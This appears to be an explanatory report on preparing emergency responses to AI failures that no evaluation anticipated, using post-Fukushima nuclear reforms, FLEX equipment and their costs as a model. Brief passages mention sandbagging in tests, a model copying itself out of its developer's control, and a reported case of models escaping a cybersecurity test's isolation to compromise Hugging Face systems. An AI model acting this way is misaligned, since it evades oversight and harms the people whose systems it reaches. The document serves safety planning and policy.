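# Emergency response for AI failures that no evaluation anticipated

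## What is a failure beyond the evaluated threat model?

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, test each new model for a short list of dangers before release. The list usually includes help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and some form of the model acting against its operators. For each danger, the company describes how the harm could occur, and these scenarios make up its threat model. An unevaluated failure is a harmful event that matches none of these scenarios or breaks an assumption behind the tests. Preparing for such events is a fairly new problem in AI, though the nuclear power industry has long faced it.

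### From threat model to safeguard

For example, one scenario in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is that a person with basic technical training uses a model to make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI turns this scenario into a capability threshold called High, which a model crosses if it gives such a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Evaluations then test what the model can do. For biological weapons, they cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and check whether the model can work with tools, for instance to order materials online. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model within the framework's scope, with a warning score fixed in advance, and experts can follow up with slower work such as laboratory studies. An internal group of senior staff reviews the results and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership,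 which decides. A model that crosses High needs safeguards before release, and one that crosses the next threshold, Critical, needs them while it is still in development.

This can work as intended for a danger on the list. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, concluded that the company's Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity, so it needed stronger safeguards.

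A published policy that links dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards in this way is called a frontier safety framework. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023 and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) list four things a framework should contain: a way to identify risks, a stated limit on acceptable risk with matching measures, the safeguards themselves, and rules on who decides and who checks. Companies' frameworks differ. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs four capability thresholds with safeguards and requires a risk report every three to six months that includes the company's criteria for choosing threat models. OpenAI has added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to its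 older document to meet legal requirements. The two may define catastrophic risk differently, so an event could meet one definition but not the other.

If a danger is missing from the list at the start of such a framework, no evaluation tests for it, no threshold applies to it and no safeguard follows. This dependence on the list is clearest in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Google identifies the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and sets each critical threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause harm along one of them. It treats a model that reaches no threshold as an acceptable risk, because the model should lack the capabilities that the severe scenarios require. That inference is reasonable for the scenarios Google considered, but it doesn't extend to others. Google has separate practices for other risks and commits to keep looking for new areas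 of severe harm.

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm, and evaluations must be able to measure the relevant capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new compared with what existing tools made possible, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria are a sensible way to ration effort, but they keep off the tracked list any danger that nobody yet knows how to measure, and any harm that builds slowly while a remedy is still feasible. OpenAI keeps a second list, of research categories, for some dangers that do not yet meet the criteria.

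Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Only one criterion bears directly on unlisted dangers, a commitment to a process for finding new kinds of risk, and every company scored between 0 and 10% on it. Most of the twelve monitored two to four areas of risk. The scores measure published commitments, so a company with a good internal process but a terse document would score badly. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework and Google's April 2026 version.

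### Three kinds of unevaluated failure

The simplest kind is an unlisted danger. Suppose several hundred hospitals use purchasing agents that all run on the same model. A false rumour of a saline shortage spreads, every agent orders early as a precaution, and by evening the hospitals that still order by hand cannot get any. There was no attacker, the model has no dangerous skill, and each agent did what its users wanted. Nobody at the developer had anticipated this. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes other cases that have been imagined but for which current frameworks lack explicit triggers, including a cyberattack that cascades into the biosafety procedures of research laboratories, and a model that copies itself out of its developer's hands but then fails to improve itself. When an unlisted danger occurs, responders have no alarm to alert them,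 and nobody has been assigned to handle it.

A discounted danger is one that somebody listed but judged too unlikely to plan for. Suppose a security team considers whether two senior engineers might conspire to strip a model's safeguards and sell access to the result. The team thinks this very improbable and plans for a single rogue employee. It may well be right about the odds, but then two engineers do it. Real companies also leave dangers out of their plans, though not always because they think them unlikely. Anthropic (2026) records in its version history that in May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the scope of the security standard it then used. Stelling and colleagues report that Cohere left self-replicating AI out of its framework because research on the likelihood of such risks is immature. Weak evidence about a danger's likelihood doesn't show that the danger is unlikely,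 but the effect on planning is the same. Because a discounted scenario is already on paper, writing a one-page response plan for it would take little work.

The last kind is a listed danger that occurs after an assumption behind the testing stops being true. For example, a developer tests whether its model can break into the control systems of a power grid, finds that it cannot, and releases it with ordinary safeguards. Three months later, a customer connects the model to a new tool that lets it keep notes over weeks of work, and the model can now break in. The test result is out of date, though the developer was not careless. OpenAI allows for this by treating any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also says that sandbagging, where a model performs differently in tests than in real use, would undermine the tests. Developers state some of their assumptions openly.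 Google judges how far its models can speed up AI research partly by its own progress, because it does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into such research. Other assumptions become apparent when they fail. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a case in which the company's models got past the controls isolating a cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

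When an assumption breaks, the developer may already have a good plan, but the plan takes effect only when a model crosses a threshold, and the tests have placed the model safely below it. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that a new model had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

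### Design basis

In nuclear engineering, a plant's design basis is the set of events and conditions it is designed and licensed to withstand, such as the break of a large pipe, the loss of outside electricity, or an earthquake or flood of a stated size. The operator must convince a regulator that the plant would withstand each of them. A beyond-design-basis event is more severe than anything in that set, or different from it. If the walls and pumps are designed for a five-metre flood, a nine-metre flood is beyond the design basis. So is a five-metre flood on a day when a fire has already disabled the pumps, if the designers never considered the two together.

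The term describes what the licence covers, which is narrower than what engineers have imagined. That nine-metre flood could be one that nobody thought possible, that the designers dismissed as too rare, or that they ruled out with a faulty calculation about the coast. AI failures can go unevaluated for the same three reasons. The analogy is imperfect because a regulator holds a plant to its design basis, while a developer writes its threat model largely for itself and can revise it quickly. Anthropic, for example, brought five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, some with only minor changes.

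Nuclear power is the main comparison for AI because it is a mature industry that, despite decades of formal accident analysis, still had to prepare for events outside that analysis. Outsiders can inspect those preparations and estimate their cost, as with FLEX, the American programme of portable pumps and generators. Mengesha cites pandemic preparedness and cybersecurity as precedents alongside nuclear power. Both are useful, but neither has such a sharp formal line between the events its planners have analysed and the rest. AI developers also compare themselves with the nuclear industry. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI sets a long-term aim of producing safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. It concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because new complexity emerges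 at each level of AI capability. If so, AI developers need plans for events outside their analysis more than reactor operators do, since their analysis covers less.

### Prevention, response and recovery

Prevention keeps a harmful event from starting. Response means noticing the event once it is under way, stopping it and limiting its spread. Recovery means repairing the damage afterwards and deciding whether the system may run again. In the saline case, a cap on unusual orders would have been prevention. The response would be for a buyer to spot the pattern, suspend the agents and put staff on the telephone. Recovery would involve moving stock to the hospitals that ran short, cancelling the duplicate orders and working out what happened. Only the cap would have required anyone to think of panic buying beforehand. The buyer can suspend the agents without knowing why they are misbehaving,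 provided someone has given the buyer a way to do it.

Mengesha argues that AI safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect the capacity to respond together when prevention fails. Even prevention that works 99% of the time, on this view, is unlikely to contain everything in a complex society. Mengesha does not want less prevention, and accepts that it still comes first where the survival of humanity is at stake, but argues that additional effort would do the most good if it went to response. Companies also have an economic reason to underinvest in readiness, since it benefits everybody while the cost falls on whichever company slows down or pays for standby staff. Mengesha's case rests on argument and a reading of the policy literature, not on measurements of readiness inside companies, and some developers do plan for response. Google counts monitoring and response among its safeguards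 for released models, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has a section on incident response and disclosure.

Even well-funded emergency response can do little about harms that are over before anyone can act or that cannot be undone. OpenAI designed its fifth criterion to select for such harms, so response is weakest against many of the dangers that OpenAI's tracked list puts first. Response can help most with harms that unfold over hours or weeks and that someone can still reverse, which the same criterion leaves out.

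### Planning without a list

A plan for unlisted failures cannot simply be a longer list of scenarios, because the longer list will still omit some failures. But a plan that names no scenarios easily turns into a set of good intentions about vigilance and cooperation, and no exercise could test whether a company had lived up to them.

Existing proposals are based on specific scenarios, but some of their advice applies more widely. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) based their advice to the US government on three scenarios: an AI system that escapes human control after speeding up AI research, a foreign theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and users who get round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They call the scenarios illustrative and do not claim to cover every way a threat could appear. Much of what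 they recommend would also be useful in an emergency outside these scenarios. Examples include an expert-staffed hotline, resident inspectors at AI companies, regular drills and a clear division of work between agencies.

Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans for a shared library of scenarios. The library would cover only the scenarios listed in it, but the reasoning in the filings might still help with other events, because each organisation would have shown the others how it gets from a warning to a decision. The registry is still a proposal, so this is untested.

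Scenarios may be better used to test a plan. Mengesha points to robust decision making, in which planners try one strategy against hundreds of plausible futures and look for the ones where it fails. The plan itself can then leave causes out. For example, it might say, "We can stop every copy of this model that we host within thirty minutes, at night, without the model's help." An examiner can check that claim by timing the response to an emergency that the people being tested have never seen. Nuclear planners similarly identify safety functions, which are tasks, such as cooling the fuel, that must continue whatever the cause of the trouble. A spare pump that can cool the fuel is useful whether a flood, a fire or something nobody thought of stopped the first one.

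## How do nuclear plants prepare for accidents outside their design basis?

American nuclear plants keep portable pumps and generators that staff can connect to a reactor when the built-in equipment fails, whatever the reason. Many of these machines arrived after March 2011, when a tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant on Japan's north-eastern coast. Three reactors there had already shut down as designed, but they lost their cooling and their fuel overheated. In response, American regulators had operators recalculate the floods and earthquakes that each site might face. They also took the less usual step of telling operators to assume that a plant had already lost its power and its normal means of removing heat, and to plan from there.

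### What failed at Fukushima Daiichi

A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying, and the fuel will eventually melt unless something carries the heat away. Most of the pumps that do this run on alternating current from the grid, or from diesel generators on the site if the grid fails. Batteries supply direct current to instruments and controls, but they run down within hours.

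At 14:46 on 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut all outside power to Fukushima Daiichi. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and shut down automatically, while Units 4, 5 and 6 were already out of service for maintenance. The diesel generators started. The plant seems to have responded normally up to this point, according to *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* (Miller, Cubbage and colleagues, 2011), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

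The first wave arrived about forty minutes later. *Lessons Learned from the Nuclear Accident* (2012), a review by the American industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), estimates that the tsunami reached 14 to 15 metres. The plant's design allowed for about six metres, and the ground at Units 1 to 4 was ten metres above the sea. Water flooded the generators and the switchgear, which distributes power around the plant, and wrecked the intakes that drew in seawater for cooling. Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating current. Units 1, 2 and 4 lost their batteries too, so the operators worked in near darkness with very few instruments.

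What happened next depended on how long each reactor's remaining equipment kept going. Unit 1 could inject no water once the tsunami had struck, and within about an hour and a half the water had dropped below the top of the fuel. Units 2 and 3 had pumps driven by the reactor's own steam. These kept the fuel cool for about 71 hours at Unit 2 and 36 hours at Unit 3. (The times come from Miller and colleagues, who reconstructed them four months after the accident, when much of the evidence was still out of reach.)

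So outside help could have mattered for more than a day at two of the three reactors, but the devastation around the plant delayed it. Staff cleared debris and tried to pump water from fire engines into the plant's pipes through connection points that TEPCO, the plant's owner, had installed earlier for fire protection. INPO reports that staff had trouble finding these points under the wreckage and that nobody had updated the drawings to show where they were.

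High pressure inside the containment, the structure that holds in radioactive material, made it even harder to get water in. Operators had to open several vent valves to release the pressure, and some of those valves needed alternating current. The overheated metal around the fuel also reacted with water to produce hydrogen, which leaked into the surrounding buildings and exploded at Units 1 and 3. Hydrogen from Unit 3 probably caused another explosion at Unit 4, whose reactor contained no fuel at the time. The accident drove more than 140,000 people from their homes.

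Units 5 and 6 stood three metres higher than the others, and only about a metre of water reached them, but it disabled nearly all their generators. Miller and colleagues call this a cliff-edge effect, meaning that a slightly higher flood does far more damage. The operators powered both units with the one air-cooled generator that survived at Unit 6. Plants have more margin against earthquakes, since their equipment usually survives shaking up to about twice the level in its design. A plant that can withstand a five-metre flood may have no such margin if the water reaches six metres.

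INPO concluded that neither TEPCO (the Tokyo Electric Power Company) nor the wider industry had prepared for conditions like these, and that TEPCO's preparations resembled those at many stations around the world. The review did not cover the roles of regulators and government. Its first operational lesson is that operators should promptly assess new information suggesting that a hazard may exceed the design assumptions, and should take precautions at once if the hazard could disable several safety systems together. This is good advice for a hazard that somebody has discounted, but it would do little for one that nobody has thought of.

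### How staff saved Fukushima Daini

The same tsunami struck Fukushima Daini, a four-reactor TEPCO plant about ten kilometres away, where every reactor was at full power. The water again rose well above the plant's design height, which was 5.2 metres. But the main buildings stood on ground twelve metres above the sea, and one outside power source survived. Most of the damage was nearer the shore, in the buildings that held the pumps for passing the reactors' heat to the ocean. Units 1, 2 and 4 could no longer pass heat to the ocean, but one pump room at Unit 3 stayed dry.

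In his account of the recovery, *East Japan Earthquake on March 11, 2011 and Emergency Response*, Masuda (2014), who was in charge of the site, writes that the operators could still put water into the reactors. At Unit 1 they first used a steam-driven pump and then the plant's make-up water system. This kept the fuel covered but did not remove the heat from the building, and the staff had limited time to find a way to do that. According to TEPCO's log for 12 March, they also spent that day preparing a line for venting the containment.

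Around midnight on the first night, with tsunami alerts still in force, teams walked through the dark, flooded buildings to find out what still worked. They decided to concentrate on one of the two main heat-removal systems at each damaged unit. The next day they sent for motors, cable, transformers and generator trucks. A military cargo plane brought motors from Toshiba, and trucks brought more from another TEPCO plant. On 13 March about 200 people laid nine kilometres of temporary cable to the pumps from the surviving power supplies and the generator trucks. Masuda estimated that this job normally takes 20 people more than a month. Unit 1's heat-removal pump started at 01:24 on 14 March, and by 07:15 the next day all four reactors had reached cold shutdown, a stable state in which the cooling water is below boiling point.

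Daini and Daiichi had the same owner and broadly similar preparations, and the crews at both plants were determined. But Daini's staff still had a power source to run a cable from, and enough working equipment to keep water in the reactors for the two and a half days that the repair took. Daini's recovery therefore doesn't prove that a determined crew could also have saved Daiichi.

Daini is better evidence about what a crew runs short of. The staff had to get motors and cable from elsewhere. Contractors who would normally have done the heavy work could not reach the site, so TEPCO's employees did most of it. The generator trucks needed refuelling every three hours. The earthquake came on a Friday afternoon, when plenty of people were at work, and Masuda thought it important to settle in advance how staff would assemble at night or at a weekend. TEPCO later stocked spare motors and cables,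 and formed teams to replace motors, repair pumps, connect cables and clear debris. Each team trains once or twice a month. Masuda compares this to carrying a spare tyre and knowing how to fit it, which he thinks matters more than building a car that never has a puncture.

### American precautions before 2011

American regulators had considered a total loss of alternating current long before Fukushima. A rule from the 1980s required each plant to survive such a blackout for a specified time, which was four to eight hours for every operating plant. Operators worked out the time from the number and reliability of the plant's emergency generators, how often the grid was likely to fail, and how soon it would probably come back.

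The weakness was in how these factors were combined. Suppose the grid fails once in 20 years, and each of two generators fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three will coincide about once in 200,000 years. Suppose also that a flood large enough to disable both the generators and the power lines comes once in 1,000 years. Floods alone would then cause blackouts 200 times as often as the three independent failures would, and repair crews would not restore power by morning. The NRC's guidance considered high winds and snow as threats to the grid but left out floods and earthquakes. It did not consider a single natural event that disabled the grid and the generators together, as happened in Japan. The blackout rule also did not require plants to keep their used fuel cool.

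After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC required plants to prepare for losing large areas to explosion or fire, first through an order in February 2002 and later through a permanent regulation. A crashing airliner could hit almost any part of a plant, so nobody could predict which pumps and cables would survive. According to *Upgrades to Backup Safety Systems Part of Fukushima Response*, a fact sheet from the American industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, companies instead asked what they would need to cool the reactor and the used fuel if the installed systems were gone. They bought portable generators, pumps, battery packs and chargers, and stored them away from the main buildings.

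This was already most of the idea behind the later reforms, but the equipment was still tailored to an air attack. The guidance required each plant to have only enough for one reactor, because the scenario was an attack on one reactor. Operators had to store the equipment more than 91 metres from anything the explosion might damage, but they didn't have to protect it from floods, earthquakes or high winds. Miller and colleagues thought it could have helped in an accident like Fukushima's if it survived and only one reactor needed it. Small decisions about quantities and storage can tie even a general plan to the scenario it was first written for.

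### Planning from the damage

The NRC set up its Near-Term Task Force within weeks of the Fukushima accident, and the task force reported in July 2011. It judged that American plants could safely keep running, but it called the rules for events beyond the design basis a patchwork. The NRC had added these rules one at a time as problems came to light, and had left some precautions to voluntary industry schemes.

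One of its twelve recommendations was a new three-stage plan for long blackouts. Permanently installed equipment would keep the fuel cool for at least the first eight hours with little work from the operators. During those hours, staff would set up portable equipment to keep it cool until at least 72 hours into the blackout. By then, equipment stored off site would have arrived and could take over for as long as necessary.

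On 12 March 2012, a year after the earthquake, the NRC issued Order EA-12-049, which required every American nuclear plant to be able to cope indefinitely without its permanently installed sources of alternating current. The old rule had in effect been based on how long a blackout was likely to last. The new order required operators to assume that a plant had lost both this power and normal access to its heat sink, the sea, river or other body of water that finally takes away its heat. They then had to show how they would cool the fuel in the reactor, cool the used fuel in its storage pool, and maintain the containment.

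The plant in the earlier example has walls that can hold back a five-metre flood. If its engineers decide that six metres is possible, they can build a higher wall, but a seven-metre flood would still get over it. They can also assume the wall has already failed and plan how to get water to the fuel over the next few hours without the pumps, including who will connect the hose and where the diesel will come from. That plan would be much the same whatever had disabled the pumps.

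Engineers still have to consider specific events when they decide where to store a spare pump. It must sit above the floodwater, in a building that will not collapse on it. To decide how high and how strong that building must be, they have to estimate particular hazards, including the worst likely flood.

The three functions also depend on one another. At Daiichi, pressure in the containment obstructed the water meant to cool the fuel. The NRC therefore issued a separate order on vents for the 31 American reactors with similar containments.

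The pools that store used fuel had received less attention than the reactors. Used fuel stays hot for years after it leaves a reactor and has to remain under water. Miller and colleagues noted that when operators have just moved a whole reactor's fuel into the pool, a loss of cooling could expose it in as little as ten hours. Yet American operating licences typically did not require any working electrical supply in that situation, because the reactor was empty.

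### FLEX, step by step

The industry's answer to the order was FLEX, which follows the task force's three stages fairly closely.

In the first phase, the crew relies on equipment already built into the plant. Without alternating current, that means batteries and pumps driven by steam or diesel engines. This equipment must run with little attention because the crew will soon be busy outside, perhaps in the dark and among debris. Events at Daiichi suggest how important this phase is. Unit 1's fuel was uncovered in about an hour and a half, sooner than a crew could be expected to drag a pump across a flooded site. At Units 2 and 3, the steam-driven pumps provided enough time for later help to be useful.

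The second phase uses portable pumps and generators stored at the plant. Staff connect them to the plant's pipes and cables to supply power and pump water into the reactor and the pool. NEI describes multiple sets at each site, because the main lesson it draws from Fukushima is that one natural event can strike every reactor on a site at once. The connection points are already installed and follow a common standard. At Daini, by contrast, workers had to run long cables to individual pumps, and TEPCO later installed terminals for its generator trucks so that workers would have less cable to lay next time.

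The third phase brings in equipment from two national depots, in Memphis, Tennessee, and Phoenix, Arizona. Michael Pacilio, then chief operating officer of the power company Exelon Generation, writes in *Fukushima Five Years Later* (2016) that each depot holds five complete sets of general-purpose pumps, generators and supporting equipment, as well as items for particular plants. One type of pump can move 5,000 gallons (about 19,000 litres) of water a minute. The depots commit to delivering equipment to any American reactor within 24 hours.

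A freight company is under contract to carry the depots' equipment by road or air. Because local roads may well be destroyed in an accident that requires this equipment, the industry also signed contracts with five commercial helicopter companies, and power companies made agreements with state Air National Guard units. The NRC arranged with the Department of Defense for the use of military helicopters. Each plant has its own written playbook, so that the people sending and receiving the equipment work from the same instructions. Power companies have also agreed to lend one another portable equipment and specialist staff.

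Sharing depots is much cheaper than giving each plant its own complete reserve, and it works as long as only a few plants need help at once. The task force had accepted shared equipment on condition that the plants relying on it were not expected to be hit by the same earthquake or hurricane. The two depots are also far apart, so a single disaster is unlikely to disable both. Common connectors are necessary too, because a pump sent from Memphis is useful only if it fits the plant's pipes.

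Emergency equipment is useful only if staff know how to use it. Operators write guidelines for using the equipment and integrate them with their existing emergency procedures. Under the industry guidance that the NRC endorsed, operators should also check through walkthroughs and drills that staff can carry out the procedures.

### What the rule requires now

The order applied to plants individually, and in 2019 the NRC turned its requirements into a general regulation, section 50.155 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*. It has two main branches. For natural disasters, each operator must have site-wide strategies that assume the loss of all alternating current and of normal access to the heat sink. These strategies must maintain or restore the three safety functions and include a way to get outside help for as long as the plant needs it.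 For explosions and fires that destroy large areas, the operator must have guidelines on fighting fires, limiting damage to the fuel and reducing any release of radioactive material. The regulation carried over this second branch from the post-2001 requirement.

The equipment for natural disasters must be powerful enough for the job and have reasonable protection from natural hazards. Operators must train the people who will use the strategies in either branch. They must also be able to read the water level in each fuel pool remotely, over a wide range, until all the fuel in that pool has been out of a reactor for at least five years. The requirement for these instruments comes from a second order of March 2012, EA-12-051. At Daiichi, the staff could not monitor the pools at Units 1 to 4. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), the notice that explains the final rule,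 says the instruments are meant to help decision-makers choose which problem to deal with first. For example, a crew that can see that the pool is full can attend to the reactor instead.

The regulation doesn't include the three phases. Much of the detail is in guidance, which describes one acceptable way to comply. When the NRC consulted on a draft, one member of the public objected to leaving the phases out, arguing that they gave operators a clearer target and inspectors something definite to check. The NRC wanted to leave room for other designs. The AP1000, a newer American reactor, has cooling features that make the second phase unnecessary, so a rule requiring portable pumps at every plant would have made its owners buy them needlessly.

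The NRC had proposed requiring plants to hold a drill every eight years. One commenter wanted no more than three years between drills because skills would steadily decline without practice. The NRC instead took drills out of the regulation and kept the eight-year interval in its guidance. It argued that making drills compulsory would not improve safety enough to justify a new requirement, and might discourage better forms of training. This argument for flexibility is reasonable, but it leaves the commenter's concern largely unanswered, since much of a plant's workforce could change in eight years.

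Operators may also change their strategies without prior NRC approval, provided they show that they still comply and keep records. Some commenters wanted the NRC to require approval for any change that made a strategy less effective. The NRC replied that the effect of a change is often hard to judge. A larger pump, for example, delivers more water but burns its fuel faster and has to stop sooner for refuelling.

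A more serious gap is that the regulation requires operators to protect the equipment only against hazards as large as those in the plant's design basis, even though the equipment is meant for larger events. Because of the cliff edge at Units 5 and 6, Miller and colleagues had proposed keeping blackout equipment five to six metres above the design flood level or in watertight enclosures. When the NRC's commissioners voted on the rule in 2019, they were divided over how much protection to require. Many plants may have better protection than the rule requires. NEI says that under the flood reviews that followed the accident, every site had to show it could still use FLEX during severe flooding.

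Planners who assume a damaged state don't have to guess its cause, but they still have to guess how bad the damage will be. The natural-disaster branch assumes the loss of alternating current and does not mention the batteries. Three units at Daiichi lost their batteries as well, and with them most of the instruments the crew needed to tell which reactor was in the worst trouble. The guidelines for explosions and fires may help in such a case, since they deal with the loss of whole areas of a plant, but the regulation requires equipment to be protected from natural hazards only under the natural-disaster branch.

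### France's hardened core

France put more emphasis on permanent equipment. After Fukushima, its nuclear safety authority required the national power company, EDF, to give its plants a "hardened core". This is a limited set of fixed equipment, including an additional diesel generator for each reactor and an emergency water supply, built to survive earthquakes and floods well beyond those in the original design. EDF also created a rapid-response force, known by its French initials, FARN. Its crews are stationed at regional bases and can travel to any of the company's plants with their own pumps and generators.

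The French design helps most in the first hours, when FLEX is weakest. A generator in a reinforced building can start without anyone finding, moving or connecting it. Equipment that takes half a day to set up is little help to a plant that loses cooling as quickly as Unit 1 did. But fixed equipment is slow to build, and it may fail along with everything else if the damage is of a kind its designers did not consider. Workers can move a pump on a trailer to wherever there is still a working pipe.

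The two countries also differ on who does the work. The American depots mainly deliver machines, and the plant's own staff connect them, with whatever help other power companies can send. FARN sends a crew with its machines. Daini's staff worked for days without knowing what had happened to their families, and INPO concluded that emergency plans should allow for the strain a disaster puts on responders. Crews from another part of the country would arrive fresh and would not have just lost their own homes.

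### Frequency returns

In July 2026 the NRC proposed new rules for licensing reactors, following a presidential order that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks". The proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would formally define "beyond design basis event" for the first time in the agency's general list of terms. Future applicants would sort events largely by how often they expect each one to begin, using thresholds in guidance. Existing operators could adopt the definitions voluntarily.

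The NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a set of slides for a public meeting in August, describes how regulatory treatment would vary with the rarity of an event. Applicants would analyse design-basis events with the traditional cautious methods. For rarer events, they could use realistic assumptions if they examined the main uncertainties and looked for cliff edges, where a small change in conditions makes the outcome much worse. The rarest events would receive no regulatory treatment unless a regulation specifically required it. The NRC expected to publish the final rule in December 2026.

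There is a good case for using frequency thresholds to exclude very rare events, because an applicant who has to analyse every remote possibility will spend less time on the likely ones. But the thresholds rely on estimates of frequency, which are least trustworthy for these very rare events. An applicant could drop a flood from the analysis because the records made it look improbable enough. The applicant would still have to analyse a total loss of alternating current, however low its calculated frequency, because a regulation already names it.

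## What did the nuclear reforms cost, and how did regulators decide how much was enough?

The NRC estimated that American nuclear companies paid about $29 million per site to prepare for accidents beyond their plants' design basis. Only a small part of that went on portable pumps and generators, and far more went on permanent changes, including connections to the plant and buildings to protect the machines. The NRC's commissioners had decided that plants needed the main precautions to be adequately safe, so the agency did not have to show that these were worth the price, but later proposals faced more resistance.

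### What the money bought

According to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* (2016), the March 2012 orders on coping strategies and fuel-pool gauges, together with some related voluntary work by the industry, cost $1.9 billion in present value, which counts later spending for less than spending today. This figure uses a 7% yearly discount rate, at which $1 million spent in ten years counts as about $510,000. The total rises to $2.3 billion at a 3% rate and, with no discounting, to $2.5 billion in 2013 dollars. The rate makes fairly little difference because sites paid most of the cost at the start. The average site paid $29 million initially and pays about $170,000 a year after that.

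The order on coping strategies accounts for about $1.6 billion of the upfront spending.

| What the money bought | All sites | Average site |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to installed equipment for the first hours, such as protected water tanks | $270 million | $4.2 million |
| Portable equipment at the plant, and the connections for it | $450 million | $6.9 million |
| Equipment from elsewhere, including the two national depots | $130 million | $2.0 million |
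| Supporting work, such as fuel connections and low-energy lighting | $150 million | $2.3 million |
| Storage buildings and staging areas | $440 million | $6.8 million |
| Plans, procedures and initial training | $130 million | $2.0 million |

The portable machines cost about $70 million nationwide, less than 5% of the total, and the buildings to store them cost about $380 million. At a site with one boiling-water reactor, the type at Fukushima Daiichi, the NRC allowed $1.3 million for portable equipment, $3 million for electrical connection points and switches, and $4.7 million for storage that could survive storms and high winds. The $1.3 million includes a spare set of the main equipment, because the industry's guidance calls for one more set than the site has reactors.

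Equipping the two depots with ten sets of machinery cost $54 million, half of which went on large generators at $900,000 each. Staffing and training added $16 million, and fitting out the warehouses another $1.5 million. The NRC assumed that 62 sites would share these costs equally, at about $1.15 million each. Giving every site its own set, at $5.4 million a set, would have cost about $335 million, six times as much as the ten shared sets.

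People account for much of the yearly cost. A site with one reactor spends about $84,000 a year on training and $34,000 on maintaining and testing its equipment. Paperwork and updates to the guidelines bring this to $160,000, and the site's share of running the depots adds about $150,000. The total of $310,000 is nearly twice the headline average of $170,000. The headline figure seems to be low because the NRC spread the running costs over about 65 years, and most of today's plants will close well before then. The higher figure is a better guide to what readiness costs while a plant is operating.

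The water-level gauges for the fuel pools cost another $250 million, or $3.8 million per site. The NRC estimated the cost of installing one gauge at $1.8 million, with a discount for each additional one. Most sites bought two, which at many plants cost more than all the portable equipment.

Much of this expense came from retrofitting existing plants. For a site with two older pressurised-water reactors, the most common arrangement in the United States, the NRC's cost categories total about $28 million, excluding the depots. For a site with two AP1000s, a newer design that can cope for longer without power, the NRC counted only $2.2 million, all of it for plans, procedures and training. This comparison somewhat overstates the new design's savings, because the reactor's price already included its safety features.

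NRC staff estimated these figures with a model. They took the plans that a sample of sites had submitted by early 2013, worked out what a typical single-reactor site would need, and scaled this up for larger sites. Prices came from suppliers, industry experts and reference books, including building-cost guides from 2000 and 2005. The staff could not fully allow for differences between plants. Some sites had batteries that lasted eight hours, for example, while others had batteries that lasted only two and would need more of them or a larger crew. The staff thought such errors would largely average out. That may be true of the national total, but the estimate may still be too low for an individual plant, such as one that had to build an earthquake-proof water tank.

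### Why other totals are higher

The American nuclear industry usually puts its post-Fukushima spending at about $4 billion, while the NRC's estimate is $1.9 billion. Part of the difference is that the NRC's estimate excludes the separate order on containment vents and the work of recalculating each site's earthquake and flood hazards. It also discounts future spending and is based on early plans, whereas the industry's figure probably counts money as companies spent it, including any overruns. It is unclear how much each of these contributes to the difference. For someone budgeting a similar programme, $1.9 billion is the better-documented number, but $4 billion may be closer to what the whole response to Fukushima cost.

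France and Japan spent more per reactor than the United States. EDF's early estimate for its post-Fukushima work was about €10 billion for 58 reactors, or around €170 million each, though roughly half of that was for improvements the company had already planned. Even the American industry's figure is only about $40 million per reactor. The permanent diesel generators in France's hardened core cost much more than portable equipment on a trailer and a shed to store it in.

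Japanese companies have spent several trillion yen, or tens of billions of dollars. Their regulator would not let reactors restart until they met new standards, so operators built sea walls, strengthened plants against larger earthquakes and added protected backup control facilities in case of a terrorist attack. Much of this was prevention, which the American estimate mostly excludes, so we can't tell from the three totals which country got the best value.

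### Why the NRC did not weigh the cost in 2012

An American plant may run for sixty years, and its owner invests based on the rules in force when it was built. The NRC's "backfit" rule therefore limits the agency's power to add requirements later. The agency must normally show that a new requirement would substantially increase safety and that the improvement justifies the cost.

An exception covers anything a plant needs for "adequate protection" of the public, the minimum level of safety the law requires before a plant may operate. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when it sets that minimum. If the commissioners decide that a precaution is necessary for adequate protection, the operator has to pay for it or stop running the plant.

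The commissioners used this argument for the order on coping strategies. According to the NRC's later summary, they concluded that the new requirements were necessary to keep a reasonable assurance of adequate protection. They ordered fuel-pool gauges on the same day, but claimed only that these would give greater assurance of safety as an extra layer of defence. They exempted the gauge order from the backfit rule.

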